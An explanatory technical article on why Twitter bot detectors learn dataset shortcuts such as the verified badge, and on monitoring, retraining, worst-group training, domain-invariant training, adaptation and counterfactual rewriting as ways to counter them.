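
maximum AUC = 1/2 + (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)/2

A detector that relies on a single pattern gives every account without that pattern the same score, so it can only guess between them. If 40% of bots and 10% of humans show the pattern, the detector's AUC cannot exceed 0.73, even if it perfectly separates the accounts that have it. This would often limit detectors for newly opened accounts, which have few links.

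### Monitoring and retraining after release

Careful choices before training do not protect a detector from later changes on the platform. The simplest way to check for such changes is to track each field's values over time. In 2019 Twitter began returning "false" for every account in the geo_enabled field, which recorded whether a user allowed location data on posts. *Social Bots* describes geo_enabled as an important feature for bot detection. A developer tracking the share of "true" values would have seen it fall to zero.

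The badge would have passed the same check. In Xiao and colleagues' sample, the legacy badge and the paid one were about equally common in January 2023, but few accounts had both. If subscriptions had stayed at that level until Twitter removed the legacy badges, the share of accounts with a badge would hardly have changed, even though nearly all the holders would have been different.

Tracking fields in combination would have revealed the change, because badge holders suddenly had newer accounts and fewer followers. Tracking the badge separately among bots and humans would also have revealed it, but that requires recent labels. A developer can start with the model's own classifications, but these are a poor substitute, because a model that relies heavily on the badge will classify most badge holders as human, whether or not they are.

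A recent labelled sample should therefore include accounts from the whole range of scores. Varol-2017, one of the datasets that M196 trained on, was built by sampling accounts from each tenth of Botometer's scale. Suppose a detector passes 9,000 accounts and flags 1,000, and people label 100 from each group. They find two bots among the passed accounts and 60 among the flagged ones. Scaled up, that gives 180 missed bots and 600 caught ones, so precision is 60% and recall about 77%. The recall figure is very uncertain because it depends on only two bots found in 100 passed accounts. The true number missed could plausibly be between about 20 and 630, which puts recall between 49% and 96%. Labelling more of the passed accounts would narrow this range, though most of them would be human.

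The easiest correction is to reset the threshold, but this recovers only part of the loss. Even at the best threshold for unseen datasets, Yang and colleagues' model had 68% recall and 88% precision, compared with 93% and 94% on familiar data. A new threshold changes how many accounts the model flags but not their order, so it cannot help when the model scores a person with no badge as more bot-like than a bot that bought one.

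O'Grady's classifiers lost much of their accuracy when the training and test tweets were years apart. Those trained on 2010 tweets and tested on 2018 tweets had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.95 when both sets came from the same year. O'Grady concluded that training data should be recent. But the account fields all dated from early 2018, when O'Grady collected the tweets, so the study could not measure how those fields had changed since 2010. Only 37 of the users had any tweets from 2010, and a classifier trained on so few people may fail on others for that reason alone. Because of these limits, and because it did not test bots, the study is weak evidence about how fast a bot detector loses accuracy.

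Retraining also depends on a supply of new accounts. Botometer's developers updated it for years, but it now runs as an archive. According to a June 2024 notice in OSoMe's *botometer*, a software package from the research group behind the tool, Botometer's scores rely on data from before June 2023. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* entry adds that users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves. Doing so applies the old model to accounts whose badges have since changed meaning, which matters unless the model ignores the badge, as Botometer's fourth version does.

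Many developers send accounts with middling scores to people for review, and these reviewers need to know what the score means. Botometer's users often read a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance that the account was a bot, when it was the share of the model's decision trees that classified the account as a bot, and the developers eventually switched to a scale from zero to five. Reviewers also need evidence beyond the profile, such as posting times or the behaviour of related accounts, or they will tend to repeat the model's mistakes.

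Reviewing only the uncertain cases would miss the errors that a shortcut causes, because the model is often confident about them. A journalist with a legacy badge and a bot with a paid one may both receive low bot scores, and neither would reach a reviewer. Cresci and colleagues advise researchers to check a sample of any detector's results by hand, even if the detector is well established. That sample should include accounts the model classified confidently, especially those whose scores would change most in a flip test.

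## Training methods that discourage dataset-specific patterns

A developer without better training data can still change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all accounts. The loss for one account is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so it is close to 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. A model can reach a low average loss by using a shortcut that works for most accounts and fails badly on a few.

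### Training on the worst group

Worst-group training divides the accounts into groups and minimises the highest average loss in any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed the groups by combining a suspected shortcut with the label. For the verified badge, this gives verified bots, unverified bots, verified humans and unverified humans. If θ stands for the model's weights, the objective is:

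min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss of the accounts in g) ]

The table compares two invented models on the variant of TwiBot-20 in which five of the 55 bots have a badge. Each percentage is the probability a model gives to the correct label.

| | 5 verified bots | 50 unverified bots | 27 verified humans | 18 unverified humans | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
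| Leans on the badge | 5% | 90% | 98% | 60% | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Ignores the badge | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The first model does better under the ordinary training objective, but the second does much better under the worst-group objective. The second is also safer if the mixture of accounts changes. A model's average loss on any mixture of the four groups cannot exceed its loss on its worst group, so verified bots could become far more common without raising the second model's average loss above 0.36.

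Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on neural networks for three tasks. In the first, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the second, a network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. In the third, it had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "never" were much more common in the contradictions. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

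| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-group training, usual settings | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, the new objective made little difference on two of the three tasks. A large network can memorise its training data, including the rare group, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. The method worked only when the researchers prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or, on the two image tasks, by penalising large weights far more heavily than usual (10,000 times more in the bird task). Average accuracy was one to four percentage points lower with the new objective and early stopping than with ordinary training.

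There is a serious risk that a classifier would memorise the ten or so verified bots in Katyal's corpus. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. The added term would be 0.32C for ten verified bots and 0.04C for Katyal's roughly 640 verified humans, so training would give more weight to the bots.

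Developers using this method must also know which group each training account belongs to. This is easy for the badge, because the platform's record contains it. The method becomes impractical when a developer suspects many fields of being shortcuts. Ten yes/no fields and the label define 2,048 groups, so TwiBot-20's 11,826 labelled accounts would average fewer than six per group.

Every group must also contain some accounts, but TwiBot-20 has no verified bots, so only three groups remain. The group with the highest loss would probably be unverified people, whom the badge rule always misclassifies. Training would therefore help the model classify these people correctly, but it would not penalize the model for labeling every verified account human.

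To reliably choose settings such as the strength of the penalty, developers also need enough examples of rare groups in their validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared worst-group training with four other methods on images, using little data and a very strong shortcut. The validation data contained so few examples of the rare groups that the choice of settings became unreliable. If a developer set aside a fifth of Katyal's corpus for validation, that portion would contain about two verified bots, and accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

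Some methods do not need group labels. Delzer and Bender describe one, Just Train Twice, which first trains a weak model and then gives more weight to the examples it misclassified. On TwiBot-20, a first model that had learned the badge rule would misclassify the unverified people, so the second round would give them more weight. Delzer and Bender also cite independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes did as well as the special methods.

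### Removing the traces of a dataset

Domain-invariant training penalises a model for encoding which dataset an account came from. Hays and colleagues found that a shallow decision tree could tell spammers' datasets apart, and this training addresses that problem. If the model's representation of an account contains no information about its dataset, the model cannot infer the label from the dataset.

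Qiao and colleagues applied this idea to social bots in *MGDIL*, the study whose baselines did poorly on Fox-2023. They first write each profile as text with 39 fields, such as "followers_count = 705". Of these, 13 come straight from Twitter and 26 are calculated or derived. If a dataset lacks a field, they enter "unavailable", which avoids the false zeros that missing fields can produce.

However, the gaps can also identify a dataset. Only two of the 13 training datasets, Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017, contain posts, so any training record with a summary of posts must come from one of them. The later steps have to remove this clue along with the others.

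A small version of Qwen turns the text into a list of numbers, and a further network compresses the list. Training then combines three losses:

total loss = bot loss + 0.2 × dataset loss + 0.2 × contrastive loss

The bot loss is the ordinary loss for labelling accounts. The dataset loss trains a second classifier to predict, from the same numbers, which dataset an account came from. A gradient-reversal layer sits between the numbers and this classifier. It passes the numbers forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradients sent back during training.

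Suppose the dataset classifier would be more accurate if one of the numbers the language model produces were larger for accounts from 2018. An ordinary correction would change the language model to increase that number for those accounts, but the reversed correction decreases it. The dataset classifier then learns to use another clue, and further corrections weaken that one too. Its loss is 0.11 when it gives the correct origin a probability of 90%, and about 1.05 on this training data when it can only go by how many accounts came from each origin.

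The contrastive loss compares accounts in pairs. For each account, it rewards similarity to accounts with the same label from a different origin, and penalises similarity to accounts with the opposite label. For one account i and one matching account p, it is:

−log [ exp(sim(i, p)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(i, a)/τ) ]

Here sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, the sum runs over all matching and opposite accounts a, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose the accounts are a bot from 2015, a bot from 2018 and a person, with τ = 0.1. If the 2015 bot has a similarity of 0.5 to both of the others, the loss is 0.69. If training raises its similarity to the other bot to 0.8 and lowers its similarity to the person to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002.

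Qiao and colleagues grouped the 13 datasets into three periods, 2015–2017, 2018 and 2019, and the "dataset classifier" distinguishes only these periods. They did this because some datasets were so small that treating each one separately might make training unstable. Separate labels would also have conflicted with bot detection, since six of the datasets contain only bots or only humans. For example, removing every sign that an account came from Pronbots-2019, which contains only bots, would remove some of the evidence that it was a bot.

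In the 2019 group, about 92% of the humans are celebrities or verified users, and 88% of the bots are from Pronbots-2019. The dataset classifier does not penalise a model for telling these collections apart, because grouping by period puts them together. Only the contrastive loss discourages this, by drawing the celebrities' representations towards those of humans from the other two periods.

### What the two losses added

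The full method had an accuracy of 79.8% on TwiBot-20 and 96.4% on Fox-2023, the same two test sets used for the baselines. The table gives macro-F1, with the standard deviation across five training runs, for the full method and for versions with parts removed.

| Version | Fox-2023 | TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen baseline | 70.4 ± 17.2 | 73.0 ± 2.0 |
| Without either added loss | 89.4 ± 3.0 | 74.4 ± 1.9 |
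| Without the dataset loss | 91.5 ± 2.8 | 75.7 ± 1.5 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 93.6 ± 2.3 | 76.4 ± 0.4 |
| Full method | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.3 |
| Full method, metadata only | 87.3 ± 3.3 | 76.8 ± 0.1 |

The full method beat the fine-tuned Qwen baseline by 24 points on Fox-2023, but the two added losses account for only about five of those points. The paper describes the baseline as the same training without the domain-invariant parts, so it should score about the same as the version without either loss. The baseline scored 19 points lower than that version, and the paper does not explain why. The gap may be partly due to the baseline's scores, which varied greatly between runs. The version without either loss may also have kept the extra classifier network.

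Removing only the contrastive loss lowered the score on Fox-2023 by half a point, well within the variation between runs. Removing only the dataset loss lowered it by 2.6 points, which is suggestive, and removing both lowered it by 4.8. The two losses also made the results more consistent between runs, which matters to a developer who will train the model only once.

Two features of the test make the scores higher than they would be on a truly new platform. Qiao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the test data for validation and chose the model by its accuracy there, so the choice depended on labelled accounts from the "unseen" datasets. And after the removal of duplicates, Fox-2023 had 285 humans, the same number that each of its four sources had supplied, so they probably all come from one source. The high score on Fox-2023 may therefore show only that the method can separate one botnet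 from one old sample of people.

On TwiBot-20, the method did slightly worse than the one-question rule, which reached 82% accuracy by checking only for the verified badge. The test accounts may differ, since Hays and colleagues used the dataset's own test split and Qiao and colleagues kept 11,323 of the dataset's 11,826 accounts. But even if every human account that Qiao and colleagues removed was verified, the rule would still be right for about 81.5% of the remaining accounts. The rule's macro-F1 would be about 80 on the original mix, compared with 77 for the full method.

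Qiao and colleagues' model was not trained on TwiBot-20, so we should expect it to score lower than a rule that exploits that dataset's leak. It is unclear whether the model relied on the verified badge, because the badge is one of its 13 original fields and its training data included celebrities and verified users. The paper does not describe hiding the badge or running a flip test.

Qiao and colleagues also tested two language models without any training on bot datasets, which removes the risk of learning a dataset's quirks. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 57% accuracy on TwiBot-20 with a macro-F1 of 39, about what it would get by calling nearly every account a bot. GPT-5.4-nano reached 48% accuracy. The models may have avoided shortcuts from the training sets, but they also had little other basis for classifying accounts.

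In another experiment, the researchers gave their model's account descriptions to two graph networks in place of the usual metadata and post features. When the networks were trained on Cresci-2015 and tested on TwiBot-20, this raised accuracy from 60% to 78% for one and from 63% to 80% for the other. Some of that gain must come from extra data, since the descriptions, unlike the original features, came from a model trained on 13 datasets.

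### Adapting to unlabelled accounts

Domain-invariant training prepares a model for datasets outside its training data. Adaptation methods also use unlabelled accounts from the setting where the developer plans to apply the model. These are much easier to get than labelled accounts, provided the platform allows access.

Tuning, a baseline used by Qiao and colleagues, adjusts a trained model during testing by making its descriptions of new accounts more consistent. On TwiBot-20, it raised the accuracy of one graph network from 60% to 63% and of the other from 63% to 68%. AdaBot, another baseline, aligns the descriptions of old and new users in a shared space and reached 64% accuracy. The paper also reports a macro-F1 of 74 for AdaBot, but this is probably the F1 for bots alone, because macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy with two classes.

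Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BotTrans*, adapted from several labelled networks to one unlabelled network. Their model works in four steps:

1. It links each account in a labelled network to the five most similar accounts in the other labelled networks. A graph network then combines information along these links, giving more weight to pairs whose surroundings have a similar structure. Bots often surround themselves with people, so accounts in other networks may resemble a bot more closely than its own neighbours do.
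2. A component called a critic measures how far the descriptions of labelled accounts are from those of the new accounts, and training reduces that distance.
3. Labelled networks that resemble the new one count for more, both in learning the labels and in reducing the distance.
4. At the end, the model raises the bot score of accounts that differ strongly from their neighbours.

Shi and colleagues built ten networks from TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and a third Twitter dataset, MGTAB, and treated each in turn as the new one. BotTrans had an average F1 of 0.76 with two labelled networks and 0.80 with nine, while a plain graph network without adaptation had 0.65 and 0.71 respectively. A version with basic adaptation reached 0.74 using nine networks, and the links between networks, the weighting and the final adjustment together added about six points.

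The choice of labelled networks also mattered. With two labelled networks, BotTrans scored 0.78 when they were the most relevant to the new network and 0.73 when they were the least relevant. Shi and colleagues determined relevance through earlier transfer tests that used the new network's labels, which a developer with an unlabelled network would not have. They also assumed roughly equal numbers of bots and humans, which is not the case on a real platform.

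These tests cannot show whether adaptation protects against a shared labelling rule. The networks taken from TwiBot-20 all use its rule that verified accounts are human, so a model trained on one can rely on the verified badge in another without losing accuracy.

Adaptation could respond to a change like paid verification if the new accounts were sampled after the change. The critic could separate new accounts from old ones by the badges on young accounts with few followers, and training would then push the model to hide that difference. Without labels, this can make the classifier less accurate. If training makes the model's representations of subscribers resemble those of legacy badge holders, the classifier will label the subscribers human even when they are bots.

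### Rewriting posts to break a shortcut

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples with the suspected shortcut changed and everything relevant to the label kept the same. In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) deliberately built shortcuts to measure their harm, then tried this method on posts.

Zheng and colleagues used existing language classifiers to sort accounts by the sentiment, topic, emotion and values expressed in their posts. For sentiment, they trained detectors only on bots with positive posts and humans with negative ones. One test set reversed this pairing, and a neutral one had no link between sentiment and label. All the sets had equal numbers of bots and humans.

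The training sets therefore contained no negative bots or positive humans, leaving two empty cells where TwiBot-20 has one. The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa-based detector when sentiment was the shortcut. The last two columns show the result of the strongest of the three repairs, described below.

| Dataset | Normal training, neutral test | Shortcut training, neutral test | Shortcut training, reversed test | Repaired, neutral test | Repaired, reversed test |
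|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 95.5% | 78.0% | 56.5% | 90.7% | 86.4% |
| Cresci-2017 | 90.0% | 62.5% | 28.7% | 83.6% | 69.0% |
| TwiBot-20 | 68.5% | 52.3% | 5.1% | 58.0% | 41.5% |

On TwiBot-20, the detector followed sentiment so closely that it misclassified 95% of the reversed accounts. The damage was smallest on Cresci-2015, where a normally trained detector could separate the groups almost perfectly using posts. A shortcut seems to do most harm where the other evidence is weak. Averaged over the four properties, the datasets, both test sets and two kinds of detector, accuracy was 32% lower in relative terms than with normal training.

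The faulty detectors also made their predictions with high confidence. In the reversed sentiment test on TwiBot-20, 946 of 1,002 predictions had confidence above 90%, although nearly all were wrong, so reviewing only the uncertain cases would have missed most of the errors.

To repair the detectors, Zheng and colleagues had a DeepSeek language model rewrite the training posts. The prompt gave the property and the account's label, and asked for the fewest possible changes to the wording. For sentiment, this can be as simple as replacing a "hard time" with a "great time" in a post about programming. They then used the rewritten posts in three ways:

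- **Within an account.** From an account's five posts and their rewritten versions, a program tries all 32 combinations and picks the one with the most balanced sentiment. The imbalance is |e^P − e^N| / e^U, where P, N and U are the shares of positive, negative and unclear posts. Five positive posts score 1.72, and three positive with two negative score 0.33.
- **Across the dataset.** Half of the bots and half of the humans keep their original posts, and the other half get rewritten ones. The bots are then no longer all positive.
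- **In the language model.** Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten posts, so that both versions of a post would produce related descriptions.

The three repairs improved accuracy by a relative 56% on average. This figure makes them look more effective than they were, because even a modest gain on a low starting score is a large percentage increase. On TwiBot-20, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 41.5%, a 715% improvement, but the repaired detector was still less accurate than a coin toss. On the neutral test, which is closer to ordinary use, the three repairs improved the RoBERTa detector by only about 9% on average. In a few cases, such as values on Cresci-2015, two of the repairs made it slightly worse.

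Zheng and colleagues also tried CIGA, a method meant to separate relevant from irrelevant features when the shortcut has not been identified in advance. It was much less effective, and it often lowered accuracy further. The methods that worked all required someone to identify the shortcut first.

Rewriting can also change more than it should. When the prompt asked for a different topic, a post about falling cinema ticket prices became one about grocery bills, which makes a different claim. Because the prompt includes the label, the language model might also add writing patterns it associates with bots. Zheng and colleagues report that the original and rewritten posts were very similar by two automatic measures, but neither measure would detect such subtle patterns.

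### Carrying the method over to metadata

Zheng and colleagues tested only text, so any benefit for metadata is an inference. Their way of measuring the damage would also work well for metadata. A developer could train a classifier on bots with many followers and humans with few, then test it on the reverse. TwiBot-20 could supply only half of the reversed test for the verification badge, since it has unverified humans but no verified bots.

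The dataset-wide repair is also simple for metadata, because changing a badge needs no language model. Giving the badge to half of the bots and removing it from half of the humans is much the same as making the randomised training copies described earlier. A developer could also adapt the third repair by training a model to produce similar descriptions for a profile with and without its badge. Delzer and Bender compared five methods and found that a related one, adding altered copies of images to the training data, was the most consistently effective. This result is encouraging, though it comes from images.

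Counts are harder to alter convincingly than sentiment. A post remains believable after "hard" becomes "great". But a developer who raises a bot's follower count from 175 to 9,800 must also update every derived feature, as in a flip test, and the bot's list memberships will still look like those of a little-known account. Zheng and colleagues also chose properties they considered irrelevant to automation, whereas account age and follower count carry real evidence that a model trained to ignore them would lose.

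### A pattern that every training set shares

All these methods need some variation in the training data. The dataset classifier learns from differences between periods, and the reversed corrections remove only information that it can use. Suppose that 27% of the accounts in each of three periods are verified, and that all the verified accounts are human. The badge then doesn't help the dataset classifier identify the period, so the gradient-reversal layer sends back no correction against using the badge, even if the bot classifier relies on it heavily.

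The contrastive loss could even strengthen the shortcut. It rewards the model for giving similar representations to humans from different periods, and relying on a badge that many humans have in every period is an easy way to do that.

The badge was probably spread less evenly in Qiao and colleagues' data, because the celebrities and verified users were all in the 2019 group. The dataset loss may therefore have discouraged the classifier from using it. But it would have done so because badges were more common in one period, regardless of whether they would keep their meaning. The same loss would discourage the use of a useful field if its typical values drifted over the years.

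Before late 2022, the verification badge was misleading in this way across datasets. Twitter's screening and the researchers' labelling rules both made verified bots rare or absent. Worst-group training would therefore have had few or none to learn from, and a dataset classifier would have had no example of the badge meaning something else. Counterfactual augmentation could have created the missing bots, but only if the developer already suspected the badge. A labelled dataset from after late 2022, with subscribers among both its bots and its humans, would give worst-group training and the dataset classifier the contrasting examples they lack.
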